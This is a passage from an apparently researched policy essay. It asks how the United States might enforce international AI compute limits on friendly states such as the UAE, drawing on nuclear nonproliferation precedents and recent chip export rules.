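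Supporters of letting allies acquire nuclear weapons argue that the United States cannot deter China and Russia everywhere at once. A South Korean or Japanese arsenal could provide some of that deterrence and complicate Chinese planning. Some supporters mainly want to reduce American commitments abroad. Chevreuil found that specialists in nuclear weapons were the most opposed, while experts on regional security and grand strategy were more open to the idea.

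The Belfer Center's bipartisan task force, which included Gavin, considered these arguments in 2024 and 2025 and unanimously rejected them. It pointed out that governments change, so a nuclear-armed ally may not remain an ally. Making one exception would also make it harder to refuse the next country. Building a reliable arsenal takes years, during which North Korea or China might attack South Korea to stop it, so the United States would have to provide more protection, at least for a time. This last point is a strong objection to the claim that allied weapons would save money, but it is less persuasive for an ally that expects to lose American protection anyway.

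American law would make open acceptance difficult. The task force notes that the Arms Export Control Act bans arms sales to a country that breaks its nonproliferation commitments, and that the president cannot waive the ban. But the harshest economic penalties apply only after a nuclear explosion, and an ally might build a bomb without testing it. Congress could also change the law, as it did after the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998.

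## Would Washington enforce AI limits on friendly states?

The United States has lost much of its influence over the reactor market, but American companies design most of the chips that train advanced AI models, and Washington controls their export. If governments agreed to limit AI training, the United States would have strong means of enforcing the limit on friendly states. No binding international limit existed by early December 2026, so the best evidence of how Washington would enforce one is how it has handled nuclear proliferation and chip exports to friendly states.

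### What there would be to enforce

Most proposals would restrict compute, the processing power used to train a model, measured in total arithmetic operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would stop any training run above a set total. Governments would license the use of advanced chips, keep a registry of them and build limits into the hardware. A common starting cap is 10²⁵ operations. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so an expert panel would have to keep revising the cap.

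Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt the most advanced AI work everywhere. They favor using it and think the halt might have to last for decades. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models his proposal more closely on the nuclear rules. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation.

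Diplomats are still far from that point. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from nonstate actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments toward a slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

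Trump and Xi met again in Washington later that month. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions a cap, a licensing system or a pause. Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

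### American leverage over allies and partners

A friendly state that wants to train large models usually needs American chips, and often an American cloud company to house and run them. A buyer of the best AI chips has fewer suppliers to choose from than A.Q. Khan had for centrifuge parts. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

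Some of those few companies are in allied countries, so Washington has had to press its allies to control their own exports. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits on advanced chips. After American lobbying, the Dutch government let ASML's license to ship one to China expire in 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking tools to China, then urged the Netherlands and Japan to do the same so that their companies would not make those sales instead. Both agreed in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and Dutch controls on some less advanced lithography machines followed in September.

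In mid-2024, American officials reportedly warned the Dutch and Japanese governments that they might apply American law to foreign-made tools containing American technology. When Washington extended its rules in December 2024, it exempted both countries because they had their own controls. This combination of threat and exemption was much like what Gerzhoy's theory of alliance coercion prescribes. But Washington was asking these allies to help restrain China, and it has not yet had to stop a friendly state from training its own model.

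Using this leverage often could also weaken it. In a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2025), Vivek Chilukuri described foreign governments' anxiety about depending on American cloud providers and expected it to spread to AI. Richard Betts gave a similar warning about cutting off India's reactor fuel in 1980.

### From country rankings to individual deals

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created what Kharon calls a worldwide, three-tier licensing framework. Close allies would have faced few limits and adversaries a near-ban. The middle tier included Israel, India, the UAE and some NATO members, such as Poland. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* puts the cap for most buyers in this tier at 50,000 advanced chips per country, which a government could double by signing an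 agreement with Washington.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control agency, said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", and it promised a replacement. In March 2026, however, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, licensing under this draft would have depended on how much computing power the buyer wanted. Such licensing would have been a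 first step toward enforcing a compute cap through export licenses.

The worldwide license requirement is still in the regulations. According to *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), BIS enforces it only for certain countries and for companies based in, or with parent companies in, China and other states under an American arms embargo. This resembles a waiver, except that no president had to sign a statement and Congress had nothing to review.

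With enforcement only partial, Chinese-owned companies outside China reportedly bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that such sales had needed a license since November 2023. But it let data centers that might hold unlicensed chips keep using them until further notice, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) notes. BIS had also loosened its policy on China itself in January, when it began reviewing some advanced chip exports case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

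The Trump administration has negotiated separate deals with the Gulf states. On 15 May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports* reports a plan for up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and much of the rest for American companies' data centers in the region. The UAE was to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar's worth of chips it received, according to EnterpriseAM.

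The approvals that followed were smaller. In its November 2025 *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of making these requirements public.

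On 10 July 2026 BIS went much further for the UAE, letting listed recipients import advanced chips without a license. It did not extend this exemption to Saudi Arabia.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | Other sensitive goods without individual licenses | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes, on conditions | None |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | Yes | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
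| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | Yes, on conditions | None |
| Other companies | Only if BIS adds them to the list | Only if BIS adds them to the list | – |

Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) explain in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the final recipient and every user of the chips must be on the list. Controls on dangerous uses still apply, but the published rule does not limit the size of a training run.

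Washington openly presented the new status as a reward. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's defense partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. These chip rules depend on friendship with Washington, which the NPT does not mention. Trump also made it US policy to promote sales of complete AI systems to allies and partners, in a July 2025 order described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). An official who wanted to cut off a friendly buyer would have to argue against that policy.

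### A hypothetical breach in the Gulf

This case is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that any Gulf government plans anything like it. Suppose that by 2028 the United States, China and most other advanced economies have agreed to cap the training of any single model at 10²⁷ operations. A Gulf partner signs the agreement, but one of its companies then starts a training run that it intends to continue past the cap. The run uses 100,000 American chips, which is G42's reported share of one year's supply at the planned maximum.

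If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for current hardware, the company reaches the cap after 116 days. Suppose it has to report its chip use every 90 days. The first report would show that it had used 78 percent of the allowed total, leaving officials 26 days to act. The second would arrive 64 days after the company had passed the cap. American officials had about a year between learning of South Korea's weapons program and stopping the sale of a reprocessing plant to the country, but under this reporting schedule they might have less than a month.

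Washington would probably find out early that a friendly state was exceeding AI limits if an American cloud company ran the data center. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring and limiting compute, and finds that cloud providers' ordinary billing records already cover the chips, time and power each customer uses. Software can recognize AI training from such data, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

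A data center that the partner owned and ran would be harder to check. Power use and heat could reveal its size, but not whether it was training AI or running, say, a climate simulation. Tamper-resistant meters on the chips could help. A treaty would need such tools most, but they are the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread.

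A partner that exceeded an agreed cap on compute would be breaking a legal commitment, as South Korea did with its secret nuclear experiments. Israel's case was different because it never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But compute is only a rough measure of a model's danger, so the partner could argue that its model was a harmless tool for medicine or Arabic translation, much as India called its 1974 nuclear test peaceful.

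If Congress had passed a law stopping chip exports to any country the president found in violation, the president could delay the finding while lawyers studied the evidence. If the law allowed waivers, the president could instead admit the breach and declare that continued exports served the national interest. American presidents did both for Pakistan. Without such a law, the Commerce Department could remove the company from its list of approved recipients or leave it there.

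**What leverage would Washington have?** The partner would depend on the United States for its next generation of chips and probably for its air defense. But cutting off chips would mainly threaten the company's next model, because the chips already in the data center would keep working and could finish the current training run. India's Tarapur reactors, by contrast, would eventually have stopped without new fuel. Washington could stop the current run directly only if an American company operated the data center.

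Washington would probably first use its leverage to seek a quiet bargain. American officials might ask the company to stop below the cap, or to submit the model for testing if it had already crossed it. In return, they could keep the breach secret and let chip shipments continue. Both governments would avoid embarrassment, and the president would not have to defend a waiver in public. The other parties to the agreement, including China, would not know about the breach.

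If the partner refused, Washington would next threaten to cut supply. A threat to end all chip exports would be hard to believe, because it would hurt the American companies operating there and put investment promises like the UAE's at risk. A threat to hold back one company's next shipment would be more credible. In 1987, Representative Jim Leach made the same argument for smaller penalties. Washington would also have to promise to resume shipments once the company complied.

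A company that stopped work on a model before finishing it could lose some months of work but keep its chips and contracts. A finished model would be a much harder problem. The United States could fly Libya's centrifuges out of the country in crates, but a model's files would fit on a few storage drives, and nobody could prove that the company had deleted every copy. Washington might then settle for a promise not to release or share the model, similar to its deals with Israel and Pakistan on nuclear tests.

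### Do nuclear models suit AI?

The case for modeling AI limits on nuclear controls depends heavily on hardware. Belfield argues that the largest training runs need huge, expensive and visible data centers, which are easier to find and count than most software. He estimated in 2024 that the largest run possible in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts of power. The Abu Dhabi campus is planned to be that size, so a Gulf partner could plausibly host such a run. But Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers learned to train comparable models with far less compute or across many small sites.

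*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and collects the main objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons have a narrow military use. AI is also digital and hard to detect, companies do much of the research, and the technology changes quickly. Experts also disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

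One of her examples is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. They think the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. On this view, limits that Washington imposed on its partners without Chinese agreement would probably be less stable than the NPT.

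Four differences matter most for enforcement against friendly states.

The first is the role of private companies. A partner government could blame a breach on a company acting alone, as Pakistan did with Khan, and the claim would be more believable because companies already lead the AI industry. Another difficulty is that anyone with access to a finished model can copy it, whereas bomb material takes years to produce and inspectors can weigh it. Hatz also describes work by Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies got through even the Manhattan Project's security and expects AI secrets to leak at a similar rate.

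American ownership should make enforcement easier in some respects. If most of the chips in the UAE belong to companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, Washington can regulate those companies directly and needs less cooperation from the UAE. The July 2026 rule would extend this control by encouraging G42 and Core42 to become American companies. But an American owner can also lobby Congress and the White House against a penalty, and Pakistan's enrichment plant had no American owner. The owner of an American data center might also rent its chips to a customer in a third country, so it would not always be clear which government had broken the agreement.

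The most serious difference is that the United States may itself be the state that others need to restrain. Unlike the NPT's ban on acquiring weapons, a universal compute cap would bind the United States, whose companies are among the most likely to reach it first. The 2025 BIS announcement listed maintaining "global AI dominance" as a goal of American policy. In one of Barnett and Scher's scenarios, which they consider unacceptably dangerous, the US government runs a project to race to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide.

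If Washington broke the cap, its friends would have some leverage in theory. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. But both depend on the United States for their security. That dependence helps Washington restrain its partners, and it would also make any attempt to restrain Washington very difficult and risky.

### What the nuclear record predicts

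In the nuclear cases, whether a partner gave in depended mainly on how much it relied on the United States, and how hard Washington pushed depended on what else it needed from that partner. The predictions below assume that the same will be true for AI, which nobody can yet confirm.

| If | Then Washington or its partner will probably | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A partner breaks the limit while Washington needs it for a war or large investments | Settle the matter privately, with at least some chips still arriving | A public cut-off within a few months, while the need continues |
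| American law requires a complete cut-off | See the president delay the finding, use a waiver or ask Congress to soften the law | A prompt finding and a full penalty that lasts for a year or more |
| A highly dependent partner receives an early, specific threat and a promise of future supply | Stop the training run | The partner continues despite both |
| The partner has already finished the model | Agree to keep it secret or restrict its use | American pressure leads to a deletion that inspectors can verify |
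| The United States exceeds the limit itself | Lose most of its ability to hold partners to it | Partners keep to the limit for years after an American breach |

The third prediction is the least certain. South Korea and Taiwan relied on Washington for both survival and technology, while a rich Gulf state that lost access to American chips could buy Chinese ones. Those chips would probably be worse, but they might be good enough for a government that cared more about independence than about having the best model. The last prediction has no close nuclear precedent.

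The chip rules will be a small test before any treaty is. G42 and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again, and BIS must decide whether to make an exception. Letting the approval lapse would be some evidence that Washington enforces its conditions against a partner it values. An extension without a serious review would look much more like the waivers for Pakistan.
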